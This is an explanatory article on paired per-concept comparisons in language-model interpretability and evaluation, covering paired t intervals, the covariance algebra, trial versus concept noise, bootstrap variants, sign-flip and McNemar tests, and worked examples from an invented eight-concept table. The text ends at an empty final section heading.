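# Paired per-concept comparisons and their confidence intervals in interpretability and model evaluation

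## What a paired per-concept comparison is

A paired per-concept comparison measures whether a change to a language model, or to the method of studying it, makes a difference. Researchers choose a set of concepts, such as "bread" or "justice", and score each one under two conditions. They subtract one score from the other for each concept, average the differences, and usually report the average with a confidence interval. The design is used in interpretability, the study of what neural networks represent and compute internally, and in model evaluation, where the questions of a benchmark (a published test set) replace the concepts. When there are few concepts and the average change is small, researchers need to be careful about what they conclude.

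A condition is one of the two things being compared, which may be a model, a layer, a method, or the presence or absence of an intervention. A trial is one run of the model on one concept under one condition. Studies often run many trials per concept, because a model can answer differently each time.

The scores can come from sources such as a probe or the model's own reports. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a concept from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. To get scores from reports, researchers in some experiments add a steering vector, a direction in the activations that pushes the output toward a concept, and then ask the model whether anything has interfered with its processing. The score for a concept is then a detection rate, the percentage of trials in which the model reports the interference. *Can LLMs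 Introspect?* (2026) finds that for some models these rates differ a great deal between concepts, and this variation is the main reason for pairing.

### Eight invented concepts

The detection rates in this table are invented. A and B represent two layers of one model where researchers add the steering vector, but the arithmetic would be the same for two models or two methods.

| Concept | Condition A (%) | Condition B (%) | Per-concept effect, B − A (points) |
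|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| justice | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| orchids | 35 | 33 | −2 |
| thunder | 90 | 93 | +3 |
| silk | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| karma | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| granite | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| trees | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Average | 46.25 | 49.25 | +3.0 |

The last column shows the per-concept effect, also called the paired difference, which is a concept's score under B minus its score under A. The eight effects add up to 24, so their average is +3.0 percentage points.

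The width of a confidence interval around that average depends on how much the effects vary. They differ from 3.0 by +1, +2, −5, 0, −2, +5, −4 and +3. The squares of these differences add up to 84, and dividing by seven, one fewer than the number of concepts, gives 12. The standard deviation of the effects is the square root of 12, or about 3.46.

The standard error estimates the standard deviation that the average, here +3.0, would have if someone repeated the study many times, each time with eight newly drawn concepts. It equals the standard deviation across the eight concepts divided by the square root of the number of concepts: 3.46 / √8 = 1.22.

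With hundreds of items, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors to each side. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this multiplier for benchmarks. Eight concepts give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier must be larger. For eight paired differences it is 2.365, from Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. Multiplying it by the standard error gives 2.90, so the t interval runs from 0.10 to 5.90. Using 1.96 would have given an interval from 0.60 to 5.40, which understates the uncertainty.

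Without the concept names, the data are just two lists of eight numbers. The averages still differ by 3.0, but the standard error must be calculated from the spread within each list. The standard deviation is 33.0 under A and 33.4 under B, so the standard error is √(33.0²/8 + 33.4²/8) = 16.6. With the multiplier for two groups of eight, 2.145, the interval runs from about −33 to +39.

Both analyses use the same numbers and give the same average change, but the unpaired interval is twelve times as wide because concepts differ from each other far more than each one changes. Silk and thunder are 85 points apart under A, while no concept moves by more than 8 points between conditions. The unpaired analysis treats those large gaps as noise, because B's words might have been easier by chance. The paired analysis compares thunder with itself, so whatever makes it easy to detect cancels in the subtraction.

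Miller recommends the paired calculation wherever two models answer the same questions. In interpretability, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) advises testing two competing explanations of a model on the same samples, because their paired difference often varies much less than two separate estimates do. The reduction depends on how closely the two sets of scores move together, which the covariance term in the variance formula measures. The invented numbers make pairing look unusually effective because the correlation between A and B is 0.995.

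Two measurements with the same label are not a valid pair if they come from different tasks or prompts. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a flaw in one of her own experimental designs, in which one arm altered a software repository before showing it to the system while the other arm used the original. The tasks differed despite their matching labels, so she treated the planned pairing as invalid. The same mistake with concepts would be testing "bread" with one set of prompts under A and an easier set under B. The difference would then mix the effect of the condition with the effect of the prompts.

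### What the interval means

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that, if its assumptions hold, captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. Each of those studies would have its own concepts and its own interval. Statisticians call the share achieved in practice the procedure's coverage. Because the 95% describes the procedure, it does not mean that the true average change has a 95% probability of lying between 0.10 and 5.90, although people often read it that way. This particular interval either contains the true value or does not, and assigning a probability to it would also require a view, formed before seeing the data, of which changes were plausible.

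The interval is for the average effect across concepts. Reading it as a range for individual concepts is another mistake, since four of the eight effects (−2, −1, +6 and +8) lie outside it. The average can be positive even when some concepts get worse.

Any such calculation depends on the choice of unit of analysis, which is what counts as one independent observation. In the table the unit is the concept, so there are eight observations. Suppose each rate came from 1,000 trials. An analyst could then count each trial as an observation, for 8,000 per condition, and compare the two pooled percentages directly, which gives a standard error of 0.79 and an interval from 1.5 to 4.5. With 10,000 trials per concept, the interval would shrink to between 2.5 and 3.5, even though the data would still cover only eight concepts.

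The trials of one concept form a cluster, meaning that they share a source and so are not independent. If B happens to do unusually well on the word karma, that affects all of karma's trials, and adding more of them will not average it out. For this reason, Miller warns against pooling repeated answers and advises averaging the answers to each question before computing the standard error across questions.

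Published studies use different units, and the choice of unit limits what their intervals cover. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tests how well probes and other methods recognise environmental, social and governance content, and computes its intervals by resampling sentences. This is sensible for estimating how a classifier would do on more sentences of the same sort, but it doesn't show how the method would do on a different concept.

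*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which compares ways of steering a model, averages scores over ten prompts for each concept and uses the concept as its unit of analysis. It justifies this choice by noting that scores varied more between prompts within a concept than between concepts. That justification seems irrelevant, because the reason to use the concept as the unit is that prompts about one concept share it, which is true whichever variation is larger.

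### These eight concepts, or concepts in general

"B raises detection by 3 points" can be a claim about only the eight words tested, such as bread and justice, or about concepts in general, of which those eight are a sample. Both claims are uncertain because the model answers differently on repeated trials of the same concept (trial noise). The general claim is also uncertain because a different sample of concepts could have given a different result (concept noise).

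Ye (2026) explains in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so the variation between problems is not sampling noise. In Ye's limiting case, a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest, so every run scores exactly 50%. The score on that fixed set has no uncertainty, but a formula that treats the problems as a random sample would still give a sizeable standard error.

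The invented table gives a less extreme example, with 1,000 independent trials behind each rate. Each detection rate p then has a variance of p(1 − p)/1,000. Adding the sixteen variances, dividing by 8² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.62 points from trial noise alone. The interval around the average change of 3.0 points is therefore 1.8 to 4.2 for these eight words, which leaves little doubt that B does better on them on average. The interval for concepts in general is still the earlier one, 0.10 to 5.90, which only just excludes zero.

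The pooled standard error of 0.79 is too large for a claim about the fixed set and too small for one about the population. Ye cites the same pattern from repeated-run tests of code generation, where Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The first is performance on the questions in the test, and the second is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, illustrates the difference with GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy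 are wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the wider universe of questions. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scores without either making an arithmetic mistake.

Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on a family of five tasks, with one run per task, and one scored 0.054 higher than the other. She then reran each configuration three times on every task and combined each configuration's repeats into one score per task, which left five paired differences. The lead fell to 0.0035, with an interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. One task had accounted for most of the original lead, and its difference was zero on the reruns.

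Jarmak limits her conclusion to "these five fixed tasks". This is cautious because her interval is based on the spread between tasks, so it already accounts for uncertainty from sampling tasks. NIST notes that such intervals tend to be too wide when the target is the fixed set. Her caution still makes sense, because accounting for sampling does little to support a broader conclusion if the tasks were not sampled.

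That problem is more serious for concepts than for most benchmarks. Miller treats questions as random draws from a large, unseen "super-population". A researcher who writes down eight nouns has not sampled at random, but the formula still gives an interval of 0.10 to 5.90. If the nouns are mostly concrete and common, the interval applies at best to words of that kind.

*Beyond Steering Vector* has a stronger basis here because it has an actual list to draw from. It scored all 500 held-out concepts, then simulated 10,000 random draws of 100. In 95% of the draws, the average fell within 0.038 of the average for all 500, which was close to 1.0. This is good evidence that 100 concepts can represent those 500. Resampling can't show whether the 500 represent concepts in general, because that depends on how the list was compiled.

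### Student's ten patients

The paired t calculation goes back to Student's 1908 paper *The Probable Error of a Mean*, which worked out how far one can trust an average from a few observations. Student, the pen name of W. S. Gosset, first illustrated the method with ten patients who slept an average of 0.75 extra hours on drug 1 and 2.33 on drug 2. He considered the main question to be whether drug 2 was better, so he subtracted each patient's drug 1 figure from their drug 2 figure. The differences averaged 1.58 hours, with a standard deviation of 1.17, smaller than the 1.70 and 1.90 for the separate drugs. Student attributed the smaller spread to the drugs "reacting similarly on the same patient".

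The patients correspond to concepts, the drugs to conditions and the nights to trials. Senn and Richardson (1994), in *The First t-Test*, went back to the original trial, at an asylum in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and reprinted its records. Each patient's figure for a drug was an average over three to six nights, and Student rightly counted ten patients and not some fifty nights. (He also had the drugs mislabelled, an error that went unnoticed in print for decades.)

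Student's ratio divided the average by the standard deviation. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the modern form, which divides by the standard error, and obtained a standard error of 0.389 hours and a t value of 4.06. This corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 2.5 hours. Fisher also analyzed the data as if they came from two separate groups of patients. That analysis gives a standard error of 0.85 hours and an interval of about −0.2 to 3.4 hours, so drug 2 no longer has a clear advantage.

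Some of the difficulties with intervals were already present in Student's work. He described a series of experiments as a sample from a "population" of possible experiments, but his ten subjects were patients at one asylum, not a random sample of all sleepers. He also reported odds of about 666 to 1 that drug 2 was the better soporific. Those odds express the probability that a claim is true, and many readers still interpret confidence intervals that way.

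Pairing cut the standard error by a little more than half for the sleep data and by a factor of nearly fourteen for the eight concepts, so anyone planning a study needs to know when it helps and by how much. They also need to choose an interval. The t interval assumes that the differences are roughly normal, which is hard to confirm with only eight of them. Many studies instead use a bootstrap, which recomputes the average on concepts redrawn from the original list. Planners must also decide how many concepts to include, since eight were barely enough for the interval around an average rise of 3 points to exclude zero.

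## What the algebra shows about pairing

Pairing narrows the confidence interval when concepts that score higher under condition A also tend to score higher under condition B. A short derivation shows by how much.

Each concept has two scores, A and B, and its effect is D = B − A. The average effect over n concepts equals the average B score minus the average A score. Paired and unpaired analyses therefore give the same estimate of the change, provided that every concept has both scores.

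They disagree on its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. D's distance from its mean is B's distance minus A's distance. Call these b and a. Squaring gives (b − a)² = a² + b² − 2ab, and averaging each term over concepts gives

Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of the products ab. It is positive when concepts that score above average under A tend to do so under B as well. If the concepts are independent draws, averaging n of them divides the variance by n:

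Var(mean difference) = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n

For the eight invented concepts, Var(D) is 1,091 + 1,119 − 2 × 1,099 = 12, which matches the variance calculated directly from the effects. The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance. That is correct when the two conditions use different, independently drawn concepts, because the covariance is then zero.

### How the gain depends on the correlation

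The correlation r is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. If both conditions have the same variance σ², the variance of the mean difference is 2σ²/n without pairing and 2σ²(1 − r)/n with it, so pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and shortens the interval by 29%, since the width depends on the square root of the variance. A correlation of 0.75 halves the width.

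*Geographic pair-matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* derives the same ratio for trials that pair groups of people by location, and uses its inverse, 1/(1 − r), to measure efficiency. An unpaired study of concepts would need 1/(1 − r) times as many concepts per condition to be as precise as a paired one. That is twice as many when the correlation r is 0.5 and ten times as many when it is 0.9.

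When the two conditions have unequal variances, the paired differences still vary even if the correlation is perfect. Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, shows that the variance of the differences cannot fall below (σ_A − σ_B)², where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations under the two conditions. Suppose an intervention doubles every detection rate. The correlation is 1, but a concept that starts at 10% gains 10 points and one that starts at 40% gains 40, so the average gain still depends on which concepts the researchers chose.

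At zero correlation, pairing doesn't reduce the variance, and at negative correlations it widens the interval. Suppose steering method A works on concrete words and method B works on abstract ones. Four concepts might score 80, 80, 20 and 20 under A and 20, 20, 80 and 80 under B. The differences from A to B are −60, −60, +60 and +60, and their variance is twice the sum of the variances of A and B. The unpaired interval would be narrower here, but too narrow, because the average change depends heavily on the mix of words. Nicholls expects positive correlations to be more common, since researchers often compare small variants of one method.

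Pairing also has a small drawback. It halves the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread, from 2n − 2 for two separate groups of n to n − 1 for n paired differences. Fewer degrees of freedom mean a larger t multiplier. Pfister and Janczyk (2013), in *Confidence intervals for two sample means*, give an invented example in which five people's ratings rise by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 points. The multiplier is 2.78 paired and 2.31 unpaired, but pairing reduces the standard error from 1.04 to 0.32, so the margin is ±0.88 paired and ±2.40 unpaired.

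With five concepts, the correlation has to be roughly 0.3 before the paired analysis's smaller standard error makes up for its larger multiplier. With eight it has to be roughly 0.2, and with thirty the larger multiplier hardly matters. Researchers should still choose the paired analysis in advance, because picking the narrower of two intervals after seeing the data lowers the coverage.

### Miller's version for language models

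Statisticians have long known all of this. Miller set it out for language-model evaluations. His paired standard error is

SE = √[ Σ(D_i − mean D)² / (n − 1) / n ]

where D_i is the difference on question i. He also gives a version that uses each model's own standard error and the correlation between their scores:

SE = √[ SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B ]

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller asks researchers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations whenever they compare models. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance. Pairing needs no new data, but with very few concepts the confidence interval's larger multiplier offsets some of the gain.

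Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that intervals like Miller's, which use a fixed multiplier of 1.96, are inadequate for small, specialised benchmarks. Their objection is to how the interval is calculated from the standard error, and it doesn't affect the variance formula.

One of Miller's worked examples contains an error. He supposes that two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each set of scores has a variance of 1/12, so the unpaired variance is 1/6 before dividing by n. The covariance is half of 1/12, or 1/24, and subtracting it twice leaves 1/12. Pairing therefore halves the variance, matching the ratio 1 − r, but Miller reports a reduction of only a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. The paper's record listed no corrected version as of February 2026.

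He then uses 1/9 to calculate how many questions an evaluation needs to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, and gets 969. With 1/12 the answer is 727. The slip makes his advice more cautious than necessary, but it doesn't affect his formulas.

### Concept noise and trial noise

A detection rate is itself only an estimate from some number of trials, K. The observed score is the concept's true rate, which the model would show over endlessly many trials, plus an error from having run only K. The observed effect is therefore the true effect plus the errors from both conditions. If those errors are independent, the variances add:

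Var(mean difference) = [V + (T_A + T_B)/K] / n

V is the variance of the true effects across concepts. T_A and T_B are the trial variances, meaning the variance of a single trial's result around the concept's true rate, averaged over concepts. For a yes-or-no detection with true rate p, the trial variance is p(1 − p). It is largest when p is 50%, where it equals 0.25, or 2,500 in squared percentage points.

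V/n is the concept noise and the rest is trial noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives the same split for benchmarks and calls the parts data noise and prediction noise.

Pairing reduces only the concept noise, through the covariance between the true rates. The trial errors under A and B are independent, so they do not cancel, and they can hide a strong relationship between the conditions. Suppose the true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points under each condition, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 6 points. The true rates then have a correlation of about 0.96, but the observed rates have a correlation of only 0.15 with one trial per concept, 0.76 with 20 trials and 0.93 with 200. A low observed correlation may therefore result from too few trials rather than from large differences in how the concepts respond to the change.

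Pairing and repeated trials work best together. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With one answer per problem and an unpaired analysis, two models' scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

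#### Spending a fixed number of trials

Suppose researchers can run 2,000 trials per condition, rates are near 50%, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 6 points, so V is 36. They can divide the trials among a few concepts or many.

| Concepts | Trials per concept, per condition | Concept noise (variance) | Trial noise (variance) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 3.60 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
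| 20 | 100 | 1.80 | 2.50 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.36 | 2.50 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.02 | 2.50 | 1.6 |

The trial noise is 5,000/2,000 = 2.5 in every row, because it depends only on the total number of trials. The concept noise is 36/n for n concepts, so spreading the same trials over more concepts always lowers the standard error. The t interval extends 5.6 points on each side of the average with ten concepts and 3.4 points with 100.

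Most of the improvement comes from the first 100 concepts. Going up to 2,000 improves the result by only about another tenth of a point, and in a steering experiment each new concept needs its own steering vector. With only one trial per concept, researchers also can't estimate how much of the variance is trial noise.

With the same ten concepts and unlimited trials, the standard error would fall only to √3.6, or 1.9 points, which is still larger than with 100 concepts and 20 trials each. Running more trials would measure the same ten effects more precisely, but V reflects real differences between concepts, so ten other concepts would still have a different average effect.

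Wang illustrates the point with 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets a random 50 of them right and model B a random 52, and both always give the same answers, so there is no trial noise. Each model's count still has a standard deviation of 5 across different draws of questions, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that model B is better.

Rerunning an experiment on the same concepts doesn't measure this uncertainty either, because every rerun shares the same V. Wang criticises the report on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work in a command line, for computing its confidence intervals from prediction noise alone. The paired standard error avoids this problem because the spread of the observed effects includes both kinds of noise. For the eight invented concepts, with 1,000 trials behind each rate, trial noise accounts for about 3 of the variance of 12, leaving about 9 for V.

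V drops out only when the claim is about a fixed set of concepts. Every row of the table then has the same standard error, √2.5, or 1.6 points, so researchers who report only trial noise would see no benefit from testing more concepts.

#### Lowering the temperature

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists the sampling method, the hardware, randomness in the test environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of trial noise. Researchers can reduce noise from sampling by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can turn trial noise into differences between questions.

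In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions at the normal temperature, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the trial variance averages 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. The trial variance disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is unchanged, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

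When a single word decides the score, Miller recommends using the probability that the model assigns to that word. This removes the trial noise without changing how the model behaves. The method could work for a one-word answer about whether the model detects an injected concept, but not for an answer that follows a long chain of reasoning. For answers of that kind, he recommends averaging repeated answers, which has diminishing returns. In the same example, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

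### Comparing separate error bars

Papers often plot each condition's average with its own confidence interval, and readers check whether the two intervals overlap. If they don't, the difference is significant, but it can also be significant when they do.

Even without pairing, two averages can differ significantly when their confidence intervals overlap. If each average has a margin of ±1, the intervals overlap unless the averages are more than 2 apart. But for independent samples, the margin for the difference is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, so a gap of 1.5 is significant. When Nicholls put such a case to scientists in informal polls, a large majority got it wrong. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* suggest that checking whether 84% intervals overlap comes closest to matching a test at the 5% level. That adjustment is for two separate populations and doesn't help with paired data.

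With paired data, the separate bars can mislead much more, because they mostly show how far concepts differ from one another. *Error bars*, a set of machine-learning course notes from the University of Edinburgh, describes a model whose error is 0.1 lower than its rival's on each of 1,000 test cases. The standard error of each model's average could be as large as 0.5, so the bars would overlap almost completely, yet there is no real doubt about which model is better. Similarly, the separate intervals for the eight invented concepts are 19 to 74 under A and 21 to 77 under B, but the paired interval excludes zero.

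Nicholls considers two methods that score 5.0 and 4.0 on average over ten test systems, each with a margin of ±1. If the results were independent, the gap of 1.0 would be less than the 1.41 needed to distinguish the methods. But suppose the first method won on all ten systems. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about once in a thousand times, as often as ten coin flips all come up heads. Nicholls then suggests a 99.9% probability that the first method is better, but this doesn't follow, because the calculation gives the chance of the result if the methods are equal, not the chance that they are unequal.

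Pfister and Janczyk quote a warning by the psychologists Cumming and Finch that, for repeated measurements, bars on separate means are "irrelevant for inferences about differences". This is a good working rule, though slightly too strong. Nicholls shows that the paired margin always lies between the difference of the two separate margins and their sum. Whatever the correlation, the difference is therefore significant if the intervals don't overlap, and not significant if one lies entirely inside the other. If they partly overlap, significance depends on the correlation, which the bars do not show. Pfister and Janczyk recommend plotting the interval for the paired difference, either around each average or around the difference.

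### When pairing is impossible

When two studies test different concepts, researchers can't pair the results and have to use the unpaired formula. Even the unpaired interval is misleading if one study tested mostly concrete nouns and the other mostly abstract ones, because it doesn't account for systematic differences between the lists. If the lists partly overlap, researchers can run a paired analysis on the shared concepts, though the result applies only to concepts of that kind.

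The other obstacle is that two studies may have used identical concepts but published only their averages and standard errors, which leaves the correlation unknown. Suppose the standard errors are 3 and 4 points and the averages differ by 8. If the scores are uncorrelated, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, and the gap is 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.6 points, and the same gap is significant at 2.2 standard errors. Depending on the correlation, the standard error of the difference could be anywhere from 1 to 7 points.

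Wang cites the report on Meta's Llama 3 models as an example of this. The report gives a separate margin of error of around 7 points for each model's HumanEval score. A reader who treats the results as independent therefore needs a gap of about 10 points before calling one model better, and many of the gaps are smaller.

For benchmarks with one answer per question, Wang suggests assuming that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. When the two models have equal standard errors, this amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5. His evidence comes only from tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so it is a weak basis for guessing the correlation between the scores of, for example, two steering methods. Studies of a few dozen concepts can avoid the guess by publishing a table of each concept's scores under both conditions.

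## What simulations show about intervals from few concepts

Researchers measure an interval's coverage by drawing thousands of small simulated datasets from an artificial population with a known average and counting how many of the resulting intervals contain that average. With several hundred concepts, the common procedures usually come close to the intended 95%. With ten, some fall below 90%, and two analysts using different procedures can reach different conclusions from the same data.

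### Intervals for the eight concepts

The t interval for the invented table, 0.10 to 5.90, comes from a formula: the average effect plus or minus 2.365 standard errors. The percentile bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated redrawing:

1. Draw eight concepts at random from the table, putting each one back before the next draw. Some concepts will come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Average the effects of the concepts drawn. A draw of bread twice, trees twice, karma, thunder, silk and granite averages 3.9.
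3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 averages and take the range of the middle 95%.

Resampling has to draw whole concepts, keeping each concept's two scores and all the trials behind them together. Resampling the A and B scores separately would break the pairs and give an interval about 60 points wide.

For this table, the redrawn averages are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.15, so the middle 95% lies within about 1.96 × 1.15 = 2.25 points of 3.0, from 0.75 to 5.25. This interval is 22% narrower than the t interval because it overstates how precisely the average is known.

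Part of the shortfall arises because the bootstrap treats the eight concepts as the whole population, so it uses a variance of 84/8 = 10.5. The t calculation divides by seven instead and gets 12, which corrects for the eight effects lying closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true mean. The bootstrap also in effect uses a multiplier of 1.96, while the t interval uses 2.365.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calculates both shortfalls for several sample sizes. The table follows his calculation, which treats the redrawn averages as normally distributed, and adds a row for eight concepts.

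| Concepts | Width of percentile interval relative to t | Coverage if the effects are normal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 8 | 78% | 89% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |
| 40 | 96% | 94% |

The t interval would cover 95% in every row. Many people use the bootstrap because their sample is small and they distrust the formula, but Hesterberg calls this reasoning backward. More redraws make the bootstrap interval more repeatable, but they don't fix its length. Eight concepts allow only 6,435 different redraws, and an interval computed from all of them would still be too short.

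The shortfall can be worse when researchers sort their concepts into categories and resample within each one, because it then depends on the number of concepts in each category. Hesterberg encountered this problem in a British government survey of welfare cheating that had only two people in each group. The bootstrap standard error would have been √½ times the correct value, or about 29% too small.

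#### Corrected bootstraps

The simplest correction is Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval, which uses more extreme percentiles. For eight concepts, his formula replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with roughly the 0.6th and 99.4th, which makes the interval about as wide as the t interval.

The bootstrap-t estimates the multiplier from the data. For each redraw, the analyst subtracts the original average from the redrawn one and divides by the redraw's own standard error. Percentiles of these ratios replace the ±2.365 from the t table. The upper percentile sets the lower end of the interval, and the lower percentile sets the upper end. When the effects have a long tail on one side, the two multipliers differ in size and the interval extends further towards that tail.

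Hesterberg also gives a formula for a skewness-adjusted t interval, which closely matched the bootstrap-t in a large example of his. The eight effects are slightly skewed towards low values, so the formula moves the whole interval down by about 0.1 points, to between 0.01 and 5.80. Eight numbers are too few to estimate skewness well, but even this small adjustment removes most of the gap between the interval and zero.

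The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap also changes which percentiles the analyst reads. It chooses them using the share of redrawn averages that fall below the original average and a measure of skewness computed by leaving out each concept in turn. On the table's data, it moves each end of the interval by less than 0.1 points. BCa does not correct for the missing t multiplier or for dividing by n, so with eight roughly symmetric effects its interval is about as short as the percentile interval.

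### The sign-flip test

If the condition makes no difference, the labels A and B are interchangeable, and bread's effect of +4 could as easily have been −4. The sign-flip test uses this symmetry:

1. Keep the sizes of the eight effects (4, 5, 2, 3, 1, 8, 1 and 6) and give them plus or minus signs in every possible way. There are 2⁸ = 256 patterns.
2. Add up the effects in each pattern.
3. Count the patterns whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total, 24.
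4. Divide by 256 to get the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the condition makes no difference.

The sizes add up to 30, so a pattern's total is 24 or more only if the sizes with minus signs add up to 3 or less. Eight patterns meet this condition. One has no minus signs, and two have a minus sign on just one of the 1s. One has minus signs on both 1s, one has a minus sign on only the 2, and one has it on only the 3. The last two have minus signs on the 2 and one of the 1s. Reversing every sign gives eight more patterns with totals of −24 or below, so the p-value is 16/256 = 0.0625.

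This result is not significant at the usual 5% level, but the t interval excludes zero and the matching t test gives a p-value of about 0.044.

The two procedures agree more closely than those verdicts suggest. The t test compares the result with a smooth curve, which is exact if the effects are normally distributed. The sign-flip test compares it with the totals from 256 sign patterns and counts every tie. Six of the sixteen patterns counted have totals of exactly 24 or −24. The next larger total is 26, which would have given a p-value of 10/256 = 0.039. With effects of these sizes, the test cannot produce a p-value between 0.039 and 0.0625, a range that includes 0.05.

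Turning the sign-flip test into an interval gives nearly the same result as the t interval. The sign-flip interval contains every value that can be subtracted from all eight effects and still leave a p-value above 0.05. For the invented table, it runs from 0 to 6, while the t interval runs from 0.10 to 5.90. Only the sign-flip interval includes zero, but the difference between the two is too small to base a claim on.

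The test doesn't require the effects to be normally distributed, but they must be symmetric around zero if the condition makes no difference on average. With very few concepts the test is useless, because even the most extreme pattern isn't rare enough to be significant.

With many pairs there are too many sign patterns to list, so analysts draw signs at random. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used sign-flip tests alongside bootstrap intervals to study steering in story generation. They compared 100 pairs of stories, each pair generated from the same random seed with and without a steering vector. That many pairs allow more than 10³⁰ sign patterns. With 100 pairs, a percentile interval is only about 2% narrower than a t interval, so the choice between them matters little.

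### McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes

Some studies run one trial per concept and record only whether the model detected the concept. McNemar's test is the standard paired test for such data:

1. Set aside every concept with the same outcome under both conditions.
2. Count the concepts detected only under B and those detected only under A.
3. Calculate how often a fair coin would split that total at least as unevenly.

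Suppose researchers test A and B on 40 concepts. B alone detects seven, A alone detects one, and the results match on the other 32. B's detection rate is therefore 6/40, or 15 percentage points, higher. If each of the eight differences were equally likely to favour A or B, a split of 7–1 or more uneven would have a probability of 18/256, so the two-sided p-value is 0.07. A sign-flip test gives the same p-value because the 32 matching concepts have differences of zero, which flipping signs doesn't change.

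Many programs instead use a large-sample approximation, which divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. Here that gives 36/8 = 4.5, a p-value of 0.034. The exact version is safer with only eight changed outcomes.

To run McNemar's test on the invented table, an analyst would have to convert the rates to yes or no, for example by counting a concept as detected if its rate is above 50%. Justice, thunder, granite and trees would then count as detected under both conditions, and the other four under neither. No outcome changes between conditions, so the test finds no difference. The conversion discards the small shifts in rate that the study was meant to measure.

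### Simulations with skewed effects

Hesterberg compared several intervals in simulations. For most sample sizes he drew 10,000 samples, and for the bootstrap methods he resampled each one 10,000 times. When the population was normal, the t interval and the bootstrap-t both did very well, even with tiny samples. The percentile interval did poorly, as his calculation predicts.

He also used an exponential population, in which most values are small and a few are very large. All the intervals missed too often on the side of the long tail. The percentile interval became more accurate than the t interval at a sample size of 35, because it partly corrects for skewness. The expanded percentile interval became more accurate than the t interval at a sample size of only seven. The bootstrap-t did best by a wide margin.

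Hesterberg wants a 95% interval to miss 2.5% of the time on each side, and counts it as accurate if each rate is between 2.25% and 2.75%. On exponential data, the bootstrap-t needed 101 observations to meet this standard, the percentile interval about 2,400 and the t interval about 5,000. He uses these results to argue against the common rule that 30 observations are enough. The standard is strict, though. Most of the intervals missed too often on one side and too rarely on the other, so total coverage was closer to 95% than these sample sizes suggest.

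In a paired comparison, only the skewness of the per-concept differences matters. Detection rates can be very skewed under both conditions while their differences are nearly symmetric, because subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share. The differences are more likely to be skewed when an intervention helps a few concepts a lot and doesn't change the rest.

The intervals can fail badly in extreme cases. Suppose seven of the eight effects are 0 and the other is 24. The average is still 3.0, but the t interval runs from −4.1 to 10.1. The percentile interval runs from 0 to 9. It can't go below 0 because no redraw can contain a negative effect.

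Now suppose the intervention works this way in general, moving one concept in eight by 24 points. A random sample of eight concepts will miss all the responsive ones with probability (7/8)⁸, or 34%. Every effect in such a sample is zero, so the t interval and all the bootstrap intervals shrink to a single point at zero. The true average is 3.0, so none of these intervals can cover it more than 66% of the time. In a real study, trial noise would keep the measured effects from being exactly zero, but the intervals would still be too narrow and in the wrong place.

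### Simulations from real scores

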